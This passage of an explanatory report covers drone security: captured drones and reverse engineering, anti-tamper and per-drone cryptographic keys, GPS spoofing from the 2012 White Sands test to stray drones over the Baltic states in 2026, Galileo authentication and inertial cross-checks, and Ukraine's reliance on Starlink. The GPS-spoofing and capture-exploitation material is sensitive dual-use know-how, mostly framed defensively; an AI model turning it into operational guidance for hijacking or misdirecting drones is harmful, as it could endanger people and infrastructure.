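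Iran does not seem to have copied the Sentinel's stealth. Israeli officers said they had tracked the Iranian drone from its take-off near Palmyra, and one outside expert suggested that Iran had been unable to reproduce the radar-absorbing materials. In 2017 the US Army added the Sentinel to its manual for recognising aircraft by eye, which suggests that American or allied troops might meet a hostile copy.

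Other Iranian drones look American too. *How Iran's American-style drones compare to US models* (Tollast, 2025) lists the Yasir, which copies the small ScanEagle, and the Shahed 149, which is almost identical to the Reaper. Resemblance alone doesn't prove that Iran had an original to examine, because designers can work from photographs.

### An Iranian design in American service

The United States has since copied an Iranian drone, the Shahed-136, a cheap attack drone with a triangular wing that flies to its target and explodes. A US official quoted in TWZ's *U.S. Deploys Shahed-136 Clones To Middle East As A Warning To Iran* said the American military "got hold of an Iranian Shahed" and reverse-engineered it. The result is LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, which the Arizona company SpektreWorks makes for about $35,000 apiece.

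US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced its first squadron of LUCAS drones in December 2025 and used them against Iran on 28 February 2026. It said openly that they were "modeled after Iran's Shahed drones" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Two weeks after their use against Iran, the Pentagon was planning to mass-produce them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026).

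American drones were soon being captured again. Militarnyi's *LUCAS* reported that by 2 March a video online showed a LUCAS in the Iraqi desert, and Sandboxx reproduced a post that described it as almost entirely intact. In October the Iranian army said it had shot down another over the port of Bandar Abbas. Iranian television published a photograph of wreckage, but the United States had not confirmed a loss when DeCamp (2026) wrote about the claim in *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone That Was Flying*. Iran had designed the airframe, so it could learn little about that from such a wreck and would be more interested in the American electronics.

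### Copying a drone and commanding a fleet

The EurAsian Times (2026) quoted the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, on the work on the Shahed: "We captured it, pulled the guts out, sent it back to America". In other words, the United States kept the shape and supplied its own internal parts. This process would not let an American operator give orders to an Iranian Shahed in flight. The basic version receives no such orders that an operator could imitate, because the Iranians load the target's position before launch.

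To command an enemy's drones, a captor would need whatever the drones use to recognise their owner, normally a cryptographic key. Copying the design of a captured drone's airframe doesn't reveal that key. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have followed the rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy has a complete copy of the machine but not the key. A force that follows this rule can lose a drone and still keep command of the others.

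The Sentinel case seems to support this indirectly. In February 2013 an Iranian commander said that his forces had fully decoded the aircraft's data, and Iran released video that it said came from the drone. Nobody has reported that Iran gave an order to a second Sentinel. The US Air Force kept flying the type after the loss, which it would probably not have done if it thought Iran could take control of the others, although Schwartz did not say whether the flights over Iran continued.

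An enemy who understands a captured drone's software can do harm even if the keys are safe. In 2011, American officials worried that China would help Iran read the Sentinel's programs. The officials could change the codes, but an enemy who understood the software's logic might put other American intelligence systems at risk. That enemy could also exploit the aircraft's predictable reactions, the behavioral hacking that Scharre warned of.

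LUCAS may carry more of interest to a captor than a basic Shahed does. Militarnyi reported that long-range versions have satellite antennas that let operators watch live video and choose a new target during the flight. Such equipment has to identify itself to a network. It is not publicly known whether anyone recovered usable secrets from the drone in Iraq.

### Wreckage in Ukraine

In Ukraine, examining wreckage is routine. Ukrainian officials say experts could read the unencrypted computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone. That drone had no command link to take over, so the find was useful for working out how to hide from such drones or mislead them.

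Russia also builds the Shahed and has used it in large numbers against Ukraine since 2022. Studies have found that the drone's antennas suppress interference, which makes it hard to jam. Todd Humphreys, one of the three researchers who doubted Iran's story about the Sentinel, said in March 2026 that the Shahed's makers used off-the-shelf parts but gave it many of the capabilities of American military GPS equipment. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Experts Discuss Iranian Drone Capabilities* (2026), which quotes him, also records a disagreement over how the drone navigates. Many experts think it uses Chinese and Russian satellites, while others suspect a type of ground-based radio system that dates from the Second World War. Variants differ, and armed forces may know more than they publish, but outside experts evidently still disagree about this basic function despite having had years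 of wreckage to study.

In the spring of 2025, press accounts described Ukrainian drones carrying malware that could damage equipment a captor connected to them or prevent him from reusing the drone. The accounts drew on Russian social media, so they rely on claims from one side of the war. Russian units would have good reason to warn their technicians about a real danger, but Ukraine would also benefit from letting a false warning spread, because technicians who feared malware would handle captured drones more slowly.

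Fear of a trap doesn't always keep people away from a downed drone. The Iranian engineer said the men who recovered the Sentinel knew it might be rigged to destroy itself, but "were so excited they could not stay away".

### Anti-tamper and erasing keys

An owner can prepare for capture by keeping secrets off the drone. The Sentinel's squadron swapped the data computers depending on which agency the flight was for, so a loss would expose at most one agency's equipment. In 2026, after Iran captured an American underwater drone, the US Navy said the vehicle was defective and unclassified, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*. A navy might also say this to play down an embarrassment, but keeping secrets off machines that their owner expects to lose is a sound policy.

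Some secrets have to be on board. Anti-tamper measures can keep a key inside a chip that uses it for calculations but never releases it. If sensors around the chip detect an attempt to open the case, they can erase the key. Designers can also encrypt everything else in storage, so that erasing the key makes it unreadable. Erasing a key takes a fraction of a second, much less time than wiping a whole disk, and unlike an explosive charge it doesn't endanger the owner's mechanics.

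The difficulty is deciding when to erase. Several of the Sentinel's programs were designed to corrupt themselves if the aircraft did not receive the proper electronic queries at certain points. After the loss, American officials did not know which programs had done so. They had also hoped the aircraft would destroy itself, but it did not. An owner who has lost contact with a drone usually cannot confirm that the protection worked and has to plan as if it did not.

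A brief loss of contact alone is a poor trigger for erasing a drone's keys. Drones in a war lose contact constantly, and if each one erased its keys immediately, an enemy could cause a permanent loss of control with a minute of jamming. Designers can wait for a combination of signs, such as a long silence and a landing far from any planned site. But waiting gives captors more time, and if the battery dies first, the erasing circuit may have no power. One solution is to store the keys only in memory that goes blank when the power fails, but then a drone that briefly loses power in flight can no longer authenticate its operator.

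If the owner can't be sure that a drone's data has been erased, it can try to destroy the aircraft, as Russia did when it shot down its own Okhotnik in 2024. American commanders considered sending a team to recover the Sentinel and reportedly also planned to destroy it with a missile, but Iranian troops reached it first.

### A fleet of 1,000 drones

The most useful precaution is to give each drone its own key. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones and the enemy captures one and extracts its key. If all the drones share that key, the enemy can forge orders that the other 999 will accept, provided it can also reach them by radio. With separate keys, it can forge orders only for the drone it has already captured.

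Good anti-tamper hardware does not make up for a shared key. Suppose the enemy recovers 20 of the drones in a month and the hardware protects the key in 95 percent of cases. If each case is independent, the chance that no key leaks is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent, which leaves a 64 percent chance of at least one leak. With a shared key, one leak exposes the 980 drones still in service. With separate keys, the army should still expect about one leak a month, but it would put none of the 980 at risk. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a laboratory that has learned to open one drone can probably open the next.

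A short-lived key limits how long an enemy can exploit a captured drone's key. If the key works for only one day, an enemy who needs a week to extract it will find that it has expired on every drone that shared it. He may still be able to use it to read old messages he recorded, unless the system used a fresh key for each session and erased it afterwards.

### What separate keys cost

Shared keys remain in use because they let any operator pick up any drone and fly it, which matters when an operator is wounded or a ground station breaks down. With separate keys, each station needs the right key for every drone it may have to control. An army with 50 stations and 1,000 drones would have to keep 50,000 entries up to date to let every station control every drone. The capture of one station would then expose all 1,000 drones. The army can instead give each station only the keys for that day's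 drones, but this makes unplanned handovers slower.

A computer at headquarters can calculate each drone's key from a master secret and the drone's serial number, so nobody has to store a thousand unrelated keys. The master secret must never be taken to the front, because anyone who captured it could calculate every drone's key. Digital signatures would further reduce the danger from a captured drone, but each drone would still need its own secret to prove that its reports are genuine, and a captor who extracted that secret could send false reports in the drone's name.

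If a shared key leaks and a technician needs five minutes to reset each drone, resetting the remaining 980 takes more than 80 hours, during which the army must ground them or accept the risk. If each drone has its own key, the army only has to remove the captured drone from its list. Changing those keys daily takes more work than using a shared key, because the army has to install 1,000 keys every day whether or not the enemy has captured anything. If one installation in a hundred goes wrong, ten drones a day won't respond to their own operators.

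A wrong clock or a courier who fails to arrive can lock a whole unit out of its drones. Designers can reduce this risk by letting yesterday's key work for a few extra hours and by making every key last longer than the longest possible flight, but each extra hour also helps a captor. For a $35,000 drone on a one-way flight, a key that lasts until impact may be enough. A reusable aircraft that returns to different bases needs more leeway, and its owner has to decide how many drones to risk locking out by mistake to keep one out of enemy hands.

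## False GPS signals, from a 2012 test to the Baltic in 2026

Giving every drone its own key protects the orders it receives, but not the satellite signals that most drones also depend on, because those come from someone else's satellites and are the same for every receiver. GPS is the American system, and Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou work in much the same way.

### Why civil signals are easy to imitate

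Each GPS satellite continuously broadcasts the time and a description of its orbit. A receiver calculates its distance from the satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive. With distances to four satellites, it can calculate its latitude, longitude and height and correct its own cheap clock. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, a millionth of a second, so a signal that seems to arrive one microsecond late makes its satellite appear about 300 metres too far away.

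The genuine GPS signal is very weak by the time it reaches the ground. A satellite transmits it with some tens of watts from roughly 20,000 kilometres up, so the signal from a much less powerful transmitter nearby can arrive stronger. The format of the civil signal is public so that manufacturers can build receivers, but this also lets others imitate the signal. For decades, no civil satellite navigation signal carried proof of its origin, so an ordinary receiver could not check who had sent a signal and would generally follow the stronger one.

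### White Sands, 19 June 2012

Iran's claim to have misled the Sentinel did not show how hard it would be to mislead an ordinary drone. Shepard and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tried to mislead one during an exercise at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security.

Their target was a Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about five feet long and weighing about ten pounds, similar to those American police forces used. The university owned the drone and had not altered it. FlightGlobal, which covered a congressional hearing on the test, priced the system at $80,000.

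The operator ordered the drone to hover about 60 feet above the ground, and the autopilot held it there. The researchers then sent false signals from a hilltop 620 metres away. The GPS receiver followed them at once and began to report movement that was not happening. In the last three demonstrations it reported a climb, and the autopilot compensated by dropping the drone towards the ground. A safety pilot stood by to keep the drone from going out of control.

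Nobody had changed the operator's order to hover, and by the autopilot's calculations the drone was still following it as it fell. FlightGlobal reported that the operator still had a valid command link, and that commercial operators could already encrypt such links but had no equivalent protection for civil GPS.

The Hornet Mini also had an altimeter, an instrument that measures height without satellites. Its software took height from the altimeter and ignored the GPS height. But it used GPS vertical speed to predict the drone's next position, so the false signal still affected the height estimate. An independent sensor gives little protection if the software blends its readings with the satellite data instead of using them to check that data.

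Shepard and colleagues concluded that they had achieved short-term control of a civil drone in three dimensions. They wrote that crashing the drone was not difficult but steering it accurately was, partly because the attacker must constantly know its exact true position. Their test provides no evidence about military receivers, since the Hornet Mini used only civil signals. Todd Humphreys, who led the group, told Congress that such a hijacking was possible "from miles away", but the published demonstration was carried out from 620 metres.

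The drone industry thought people were exaggerating the danger. Michael Toscano, who headed its trade association, pointed out that the Texas team had needed four years to develop its software and that an attacker would have to find and track the target. Shepard and colleagues agreed that the work was beyond an average hacker, but they estimated that more than 100 university researchers around the world could build a similar transmitter within a year. Developing the software and tracking the target are not large obstacles for a state with radar, money and an electronic warfare service.

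### What Humphreys asked of Congress

Humphreys testified to a House subcommittee on 19 July 2012, a month after the test. In *Taking It to the House*, an excerpt from that testimony, Humphreys (2012) recommended that the law require spoof-resistant navigation on all non-recreational drones above 18 pounds. He wanted the same requirement for GPS equipment with an important role in critical infrastructure, and asked the Department of Homeland Security to pay for a cryptographic signature on one of the civil GPS signals. He also warned that "not even the most effective GPS spoofing defenses are foolproof".

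In September, Humphreys (2012) explained what he meant by "spoof-resistant" in *Receiver Certification for Hardening Against Spoofing*. He proposed testing receivers against six recordings of live attacks, each about seven minutes long. A receiver passes if, in every test, it either detects the false signal or is unaffected by it. His laboratory planned to offer the recordings as a free download, which a manufacturer could replay into a receiver on a workbench without transmitting anything.

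This definition is useful because anyone can repeat the tests, though a receiver that passes all six may still fail against another kind of attack. A receiver also passes if it only raises an alarm, but the drone would then have no better position to use. Shepard and colleagues therefore wanted detection combined with a way of flying without GPS. The weight limit is odd because the proposed rule would not have covered the ten-pound drone that the researchers had just brought down.

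The Department of Homeland Security, which had invited the test, sent nobody to the hearing. The subcommittee's chairman, Michael McCaul, complained that the department did not see domestic drones as part of its mission.

### Stray drones over the Baltic states

By 2026 false and blocked satellite signals were routine around the Baltic Sea. Ukraine was sending long-range drones against oil ports and other targets in north-western Russia, and some came down in NATO countries. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński, 2026) describes the first crashes of that spring. On 23 March a drone crashed in Lithuania, probably after straying off course during an attack on the Russian oil terminal at Primorsk. Two days later one crashed in a Latvian village and another hit the chimney of a power plant at Auvere in Estonia, without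 interrupting the electricity supply.

The most serious incident of the spring followed in Latvia on 7 May. According to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026), radar detected drones entering from Russia. Two crashed, and a third crossed Latvian airspace and left. At an oil depot in Rēzekne, about 40 kilometres from the border, firefighters put out a small fire and found four damaged tanks, all empty. The ministry said it could not yet confirm the drones' origin, but it blamed Russia for using electronic warfare that can change the course of Ukrainian drones. Ukraine later acknowledged that the drones were its own. Hallam (2026), in *Latvia scrambles NATO jets in latest Baltic drone alert*, traced the resignation of Latvia's prime minister to this crash.

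On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down a drone over southern Estonia. The Lithuanian broadcaster LRT (2026) reported that this was the first time a NATO jet had shot down a drone that violated Baltic airspace. Estonia's defence minister told AP that the drone was probably meant for targets in Russia (*NATO jet shoots down what’s believed to be a Ukrainian drone*, 2026). Ukraine confirmed that the drone was Ukrainian and apologised.

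The next day a drone alert reached Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. The authorities closed the airport and cleared parliament, and government leaders went to a bunker beneath it. PBS reported that this had not happened in any NATO capital since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Officials suspected Ukrainian drones there too.

The incidents continued in June and August, when NATO jets shot down stray Ukrainian drones over Latvia. The August shootdown came on the same night as a large Ukrainian attack on the region around St Petersburg, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO fighter, one drone, one district* (2026). On 15 September a jet shot down another drone near Kaunas, Lithuania. The drone had probably entered from Belarus, but officials had not determined its origin when The Straits Times' *NATO fighter shoots down drone in Lithuania* (2026) appeared.

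Late on 10 November, Belarus warned Lithuania that unidentified objects were heading towards it. Daily Baltic's *NATO jets track drone across Lithuania but cannot shoot it down* (2026) reports, citing Lithuanian officials, that one drone crossed a corner of the country in about five minutes, entered Poland, turned back and then flew north across most of Lithuania. Jets tracked it but failed to bring it down, and the prime minister said people had found pieces of a NATO missile on the ground. Bad weather or concern for people below may explain the failure. The Russian state broadcaster Vesti, citing LRT, reported that Lithuania's defence minister thought the drones were probably Ukrainian and had strayed on their way to Russia.

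Latvia's military judged that one of two stray drones it detected on 1 and 2 November was probably a Russian attack drone and the other was probably Ukrainian, according to EconoTimes' *Latvia Says One Drone Was Likely Russian, Another Likely Ukrainian* (2026). Another drone briefly entered Latvia on 27 November, and the armed forces described it only as unidentified (Reuters, *Drone briefly violates Latvian airspace, Latvian armed forces say*, 2026).

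No complete count exists. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) covers the start of 2025 to May 2026 and notes that its total is probably too low, because the authorities did not always say how many aircraft had crossed the border.

### What sent the drones off course

Lithuania made the most specific accusation, saying in late May that Russia was using false GPS signals to steer Ukrainian strike drones into NATO airspace (Livingstone, 2026, *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO*). Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of the country's communications regulator, said that Russia had increased its spoofing transmitters in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, from three in early 2025 to 36, and that their false signals now reached up to 450 kilometres. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe,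 Lithuania says* (2026) reported that he did not explain how the range was measured. The Russian government denies interfering with satellite navigation and calls such accusations a Western smear.

The general accusation has outside support. The Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications reported that a resolution of the UN's civil aviation organisation condemned jamming and spoofing from Russian territory. The claim that the Kaliningrad transmitters diverted the drones is weaker. Satellite navigation signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth blocks signals from a ground transmitter to anything distant and low. An aircraft 450 kilometres away would have to fly at about 11 kilometres, the height of an airliner, to receive the signal. A drone flying at one kilometre would lose it beyond roughly 150 kilometres.

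Rēzekne is more than 300 kilometres from the nearest part of Kaliningrad, and the drones that crashed on 7 May arrived from the Russian mainland. If false signals diverted them, the transmitters were probably also on the mainland, and the Lithuanian figure of 36 does not include any transmitters there.

Jamming could also explain many of the incidents. A drone that loses satellite signals has to navigate by its own instruments, and cheap ones may not detect a crosswind. An uncorrected crosswind of 20 kilometres an hour would push the drone 40 kilometres off course in two hours, the distance from the border to Rēzekne. A broken sensor or a mistake in the loaded route could produce a similar track. The official statements do not identify a single cause. Estonia's referred to "heavy electronic warfare, including GPS spoofing and jamming", as quoted in The Aviationist's *Romanian F-16s Shoot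 Down Rogue Drone in Estonian Airspace* (2026).

Investigators could tell these explanations apart if they had the drone's flight record or a recording of the radio signals along its route. A spoofed receiver would have logged a strong signal and a false position marked as reliable, while a jammed one would have logged no position. No government appears to have published such a record for any of the Baltic incidents.

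A Latvian officer, Modris Kairišs, suggested that electronic warfare may have brought the drones into Latvia, but that their own software then chose what to hit in Rēzekne. He said that long-range drones can search for the kinds of target their makers have programmed, and that the tanks at the depot looked like targets in Russia. European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones* (2026) stressed that nobody had confirmed this. Kairišs based his argument partly on two drones having struck the same point, but Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*, a legal analysis, says that only one drone exploded at the depot and that the second came down in a field.

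### Ukraine's account and Russia's

Ukraine says that Russia diverts the drones on purpose. Three days after the Rēzekne crash, its foreign minister announced that investigations had proved this, and after the shootdown over Estonia his ministry's spokesman wrote, "Moscow is doing this intentionally" (UNITED24 Media, 2026). Ukraine is a party to the war and has not published the investigations. Its admission that the drones were Ukrainian is believable because it embarrassed Ukraine in front of its allies, but its explanation of the cause deserves less trust because the alternative might be a fault in its own navigation systems.

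Hours after the crash in Rēzekne, Russia's Defence Ministry accused Ukraine of using Latvian airspace to attack civilian sites in St Petersburg, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace* (2026). On 22 May the Nordic and Baltic foreign ministers jointly condemned the accusation as disinformation, according to DFRLab's *Russian narratives about Baltic drone incursions miss Europe, land in Global South* (2026). Latvia's Ministry of Defence says its radar data show the drones entering Latvia from Russia, which is hard to reconcile with the Russian accusation.

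Some evidence suggests that the diversions were a side effect of Russia defending itself. Kuliesius said that interference with mobile phone networks near Kaliningrad rises sharply during Ukrainian drone attacks. In the port of Klaipėda, online bus timetables stop working at those moments, because the buses report their positions by GPS. This would be consistent with Russian units switching on all their electronic defences when drones approach. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, points out that Ukraine has launched hundreds of long-range drones towards north-western Russia and that relatively few have strayed. The Texas researchers found it difficult to steer even a single drone accurately while it hovered in plain view, and steering a moving group at night would be much harder.

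But Russia would not need to steer drones accurately to benefit. A few stray drones are enough to cause alarm, and after the crashes in March its commanders must have known that more were likely. An article in Just Security argues that Russia violated the sovereignty of the Baltic states whatever it intended, and that even unintended incursions were foreseeable enough to breach the law of neutrality. On the public evidence, Russian interference probably caused most of the incursions by Ukrainian drones, but it is unproven that anyone in Russia chose to send them into NATO territory.

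Wreckage may not settle such arguments in future. In August Lithuania's defence minister warned that Russia could use parts from recovered Ukrainian drones to stage an attack on Baltic infrastructure, according to Euronews' *Russia plotting 'false flag' using Ukrainian drones, Lithuania warns* (2026). No such attack had happened, and the warning came from a government hostile to Russia. Still, it gives investigators a reason to seek more evidence than a Ukrainian serial number before they say who launched a drone. In November Russian media in turn suggested that drones had flown from Lithuania to strike Kaliningrad. Lithuania's military replied that the only confirmed fact was that air-raid sirens had sounded there (Daily Baltic's *Lithuania’s military says Russia uses information attacks to intimidate residents*, 2026).

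### Signals that prove their origin

The oldest defence against spoofing is the encrypted GPS signal that the United States reserves for its own forces and chosen allies. An enemy without the key cannot produce a convincing copy. Toscano told Congress in 2012 that the drone industry was already working on such technology, which the military used widely. Humphreys objected that these receivers would cost "much more than double" the price of ordinary ones, and that the technology could end up in the wrong hands. The second objection is serious for an army that expects to lose drones, because every wreck could give the enemy a receiver with keys in it. Encryption also does not prevent jamming, and a jammed receiver that falls back on civil signals loses its protection against spoofing.

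Galileo lets civilian receivers authenticate its navigation messages without holding secret keys, so capturing a receiver does not help a forger. It has offered this service free of charge since July 2025 to any civilian receiver with suitable software. The satellite attaches a tag to its navigation message, much as MAVLink does to a command, but makes the tag with a key that it broadcasts only about half a minute later. The receiver stores the message and tag, then checks that they match the key and that the key belongs to a series that Galileo's operators have digitally signed. A forger learns the key only when it is broadcast, and by then receivers no longer accept new tags made with it.

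The receiver needs a roughly correct clock to judge whether a tag has arrived too late. Galileo's tag also covers only the content of the message. It does not authenticate the signals' arrival times, which the receiver uses to work out its position, so designers still need other checks. The European Union has been developing a second service to protect the signal itself.

Civil GPS is further behind. In 2012 Shepard and colleagues wrote that proposals for signing its signals were years from use and had no dedicated funding. Under those proposals a receiver could have checked each signal only once every five minutes, and a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres in that time. The United States launched an experimental satellite in August 2025 to test signed civil signals, but ordinary civil GPS signals are still unsigned.

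Antennas can help without cryptography. Genuine signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, while false ones usually come from a transmitter near the horizon. An antenna with several elements can compare the directions and reduce reception from the suspicious one. This also works against jamming, which is why the Shahed has such antennas. They add weight and cost. In 2012 Shepard and colleagues expected that even a simpler design with a single antenna would make receivers several times more expensive, though the cheap Shahed drone's use of antenna arrays suggests that prices have fallen since.

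A receiver can also check the signals for unusual strength or distortion. This costs little, but a genuine signal that bounces off a building or hillside can look much like a false one, especially to a moving receiver. If the software rejects signals too readily, the drone will lose satellite navigation on an ordinary flight over a town.

### Checking a position against other sensors

Inertial navigation gives a drone's software a position to check satellite fixes against. Suppose that after some time in flight, the inertial estimate is expected to be off by about 0.5 kilometres, and a satellite fix places the drone 5 kilometres from that estimate. The gap is ten times the expected error, so the software rejects the fix and continues on the inertial estimate.

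Most cases are less clear, so the designers have to choose a limit. If inertial errors follow a normal distribution and the software rejects every fix more than 0.5 kilometres, the expected error, from the inertial position, it will reject about a third of the genuine fixes. Tripling the limit to 1.5 kilometres reduces that to about three in a thousand. But the expected error grows during the flight. If it reaches 2 kilometres after another hour, a limit of three times the error becomes 6 kilometres, and the software will accept the false fix it rejected before.

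The comparison is therefore most useful soon after the last trustworthy satellite fix. Better inertial sensors extend that period but cost more. Software can also compare the two estimates over many minutes instead of one moment at a time, which helps it detect a false position that drifts slowly away from the true one. The software should check satellite data before using them to correct the inertial estimate, or it will repeat the Hornet Mini's mistake with the altimeter.

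A drone that rejects a false GPS position still needs a true one. It can sometimes find its position by matching its camera's view of the ground with stored images, as the drones that struck Zaporizhzhia apparently did. Radio jamming cannot block that view, but clouds, darkness and fresh snow can hide the landmarks, and open water has none. Much of the route to Russia's Baltic ports also passes over forest, where one stretch looks much like the next.

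A camera that looks for targets cannot do the job of one that looks for landmarks, because recognising an oil tank does not establish which country it is in. If Kairišs is right about Rēzekne, the drones there could recognise a plausible target but had no reliable check on their location. Designers could require a drone to confirm its location from landmarks or another independent source before it starts searching for targets. On a cloudy night, some drones that would otherwise have hit their targets in Russia would then fail to attack, and an army at war might not accept that.

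A drone's software can also use its likely position error to decide how far to stay from a border. A drone that may be 2 kilometres from its calculated position can turn away 2 kilometres early and give up very few targets. If the error may be 40 kilometres, the drone has to give up every target within 40 kilometres of Estonia or Latvia, and Russia could then protect those targets by jamming. It is not publicly known whether Ukraine's drones follow such a rule.

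## Starlink in the war in Ukraine

A military may not own the satellites that carry its drones' orders. Ukraine's forces send much of their traffic through Starlink, a network of thousands of small satellites run by the American company SpaceX, whose chief executive is Elon Musk. SpaceX built the network to sell internet access to homes and businesses, and supplied it to Ukraine within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. By the summer of 2025, Ukrainian forces relied heavily on thousands of terminals, the flat antennas that connect users to the satellites, according to *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*, a Reuters story published by Arab News.

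### How an order travels over Starlink

When an operator steers a drone over Starlink, each order goes from the operator's terminal up to a satellite, through SpaceX's network and down to a second terminal on the drone. The video comes back the same way. To provide service, the network must identify each terminal and its approximate location. SpaceX can therefore refuse service to one terminal, to a whole region, or to any terminal that moves faster than a certain speed. Encrypting the orders doesn't prevent this, because SpaceX can refuse service without reading or forging them.

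The network is useful for drones partly because its satellites fly low. Many older communications satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel to one and back down. The operator sees the video a quarter of a second late, and any correction takes another quarter of a second to reach the drone. A drone flying at 160 kilometres an hour covers about 22 metres in that half second. Starlink's satellites orbit roughly 500 kilometres up, which cuts this part of the delay to a few hundredths of a second at most.

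Starlink is also hard to jam. A terminal receives signals in a narrow beam pointed at the sky and changes satellites every few minutes, so a jammer on the ground is usually outside the beam. Arab News reported that the terminals had resisted jamming and espionage through three and a half years of war. Deccan Chronicle's *Musk Accuses Ukraine of Violating Starlink's Terms of Service* (2026) paraphrases Musk as calling Starlink the only system that nobody can jam or blow up, "at least for now". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his customers and their enemies have both acted as if he were largely right.

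### Crimea and Kherson, 2022

The best-known dispute about Starlink concerns Crimea, the peninsula that Russia seized in 2014. In a biography of Musk published in September 2023, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had told his engineers a year earlier to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast, and that Ukrainian boats carrying explosives towards the Russian fleet had lost their connection and washed ashore.

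Musk replied that SpaceX had not turned anything off, because the area already had no coverage. He said he had refused an emergency request to activate coverage as far as Sevastopol, the fleet's base, because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later added that American sanctions barred the company from serving Crimea without the government's approval. Isaacson accepted the correction and wrote that the Ukrainians had mistakenly thought coverage reached Crimea.

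The effect on the boats was much the same under either version. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, explained in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025) that the antennas help operators guide sea drones and watch video to identify targets. A boat that leaves the covered area loses both the guidance and the video. Planners can allow for this if they know where coverage ends, but on Isaacson's corrected account the Ukrainians did not know.

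The Kherson case is more serious because it involves service that Ukrainian troops were already using. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a cut in Starlink service in late September 2022, while Ukraine was trying to retake territory in the south. Three people familiar with the command said he gave it to a senior engineer at SpaceX's California offices, according to the Reuters text in Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* places the cut near Beryslav, where Ukrainian forces were attempting an encirclement.

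Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) reports that surveillance drones lost their connection and long-range artillery units lost a system they used for aiming. The news aggregator Particle.news reported that staff deactivated more than 100 terminals and that the encirclement failed. It also included SpaceX's reply that the reporting was inaccurate.

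Accounts from three people with knowledge of one command are better evidence than a single leak, but the three are anonymous. A company log of the change would be much stronger evidence. The effect on the battle is even harder to establish, since offensives stall for many reasons. Ukraine did retake the city of Kherson that November.

### The outage of July 2025

On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed around the world. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote at 10:41 that evening that it was down "across the entire front". Service returned after about two and a half hours. Starlink vice president Michael Nicolls attributed the outage to a failure of internal software that runs the core of the network (Protz, 2025, *Starlink back online overnight*).

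Brovdi said that units had carried out combat missions without video and had used strike drones for reconnaissance. He speaks for one side of the war, but the admission embarrassed his own forces. The outage is beyond doubt because it also disconnected tens of thousands of users elsewhere.

A fault in SpaceX's core software disconnected every Ukrainian unit at once, whereas radios fail or are jammed one at a time. Scharre's argument about identical weapons applies here to a shared network. Average uptime doesn't reflect this risk. If that outage had been Starlink's only failure in a year, the network would still have worked 99.97 percent of the time, which few military radios near a front could match.

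### Russian terminals

Russian troops were using Starlink too. Musk says they got the terminals through smuggling, according to UNN's *Маск объяснил, как россияне могли получить Starlink для войны против Украины* ("Musk explained how the Russians could have got Starlink for the war against Ukraine").

The terminals were especially valuable on drones. A satellite link lets operators watch the drone's video and steer it towards a moving target, which they cannot do with a basic Shahed. In late 2025 a Russian special unit called Rubikon used drones guided this way against vehicles on the highway from Dnipro to Pokrovsk, Ukraine's main supply route in the western Donbas, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). On 25 January 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advised Ukraine's defence minister, reported that Russia might be putting terminals on Shaheds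 as well.

The minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that such drones fly low, resist electronic warfare and take orders in real time over long distances. In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*, he called a list of approved terminals the only technical solution. Jamming was a poor alternative because Russian terminals had the same protection against it as Ukrainian ones.

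### The register of February 2026

Ukraine's government ordered that only registered Starlink terminals should work in the country. *Countering russian drones*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, explains that soldiers submit their terminals' identifying numbers through military software, and businesses submit theirs through a government website that began taking applications on 3 February. The ministry sends SpaceX a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX disconnects the rest.

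A second filter limited speed, so even approved terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly, according to *Starlink registration*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Censor.net. This could block a terminal on a fast drone while allowing one on a truck. Meduza reported that Ukraine's own military drones were exempt from the limit because their terminals had access to Starshield, SpaceX's version of Starlink for governments and armed forces.

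Musk said on 1 February that Russia's unauthorised use of Starlink had stopped, but SpaceX did not cut off unregistered terminals until 5 February, so his statement was either premature or referred only to drones. According to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, the cutoff worsened Russian communications, and Russian units had to rely mainly on traditional means for several days. The public record does not show how much of the loss they later recovered.

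OSW wrote that the vast majority of users on the Ukrainian side had registered in time, and cited Beskrestnov's view that the cutoff caused Ukraine no serious problems. Beskrestnov was responsible for the project, so he may have been inclined to judge it favorably.

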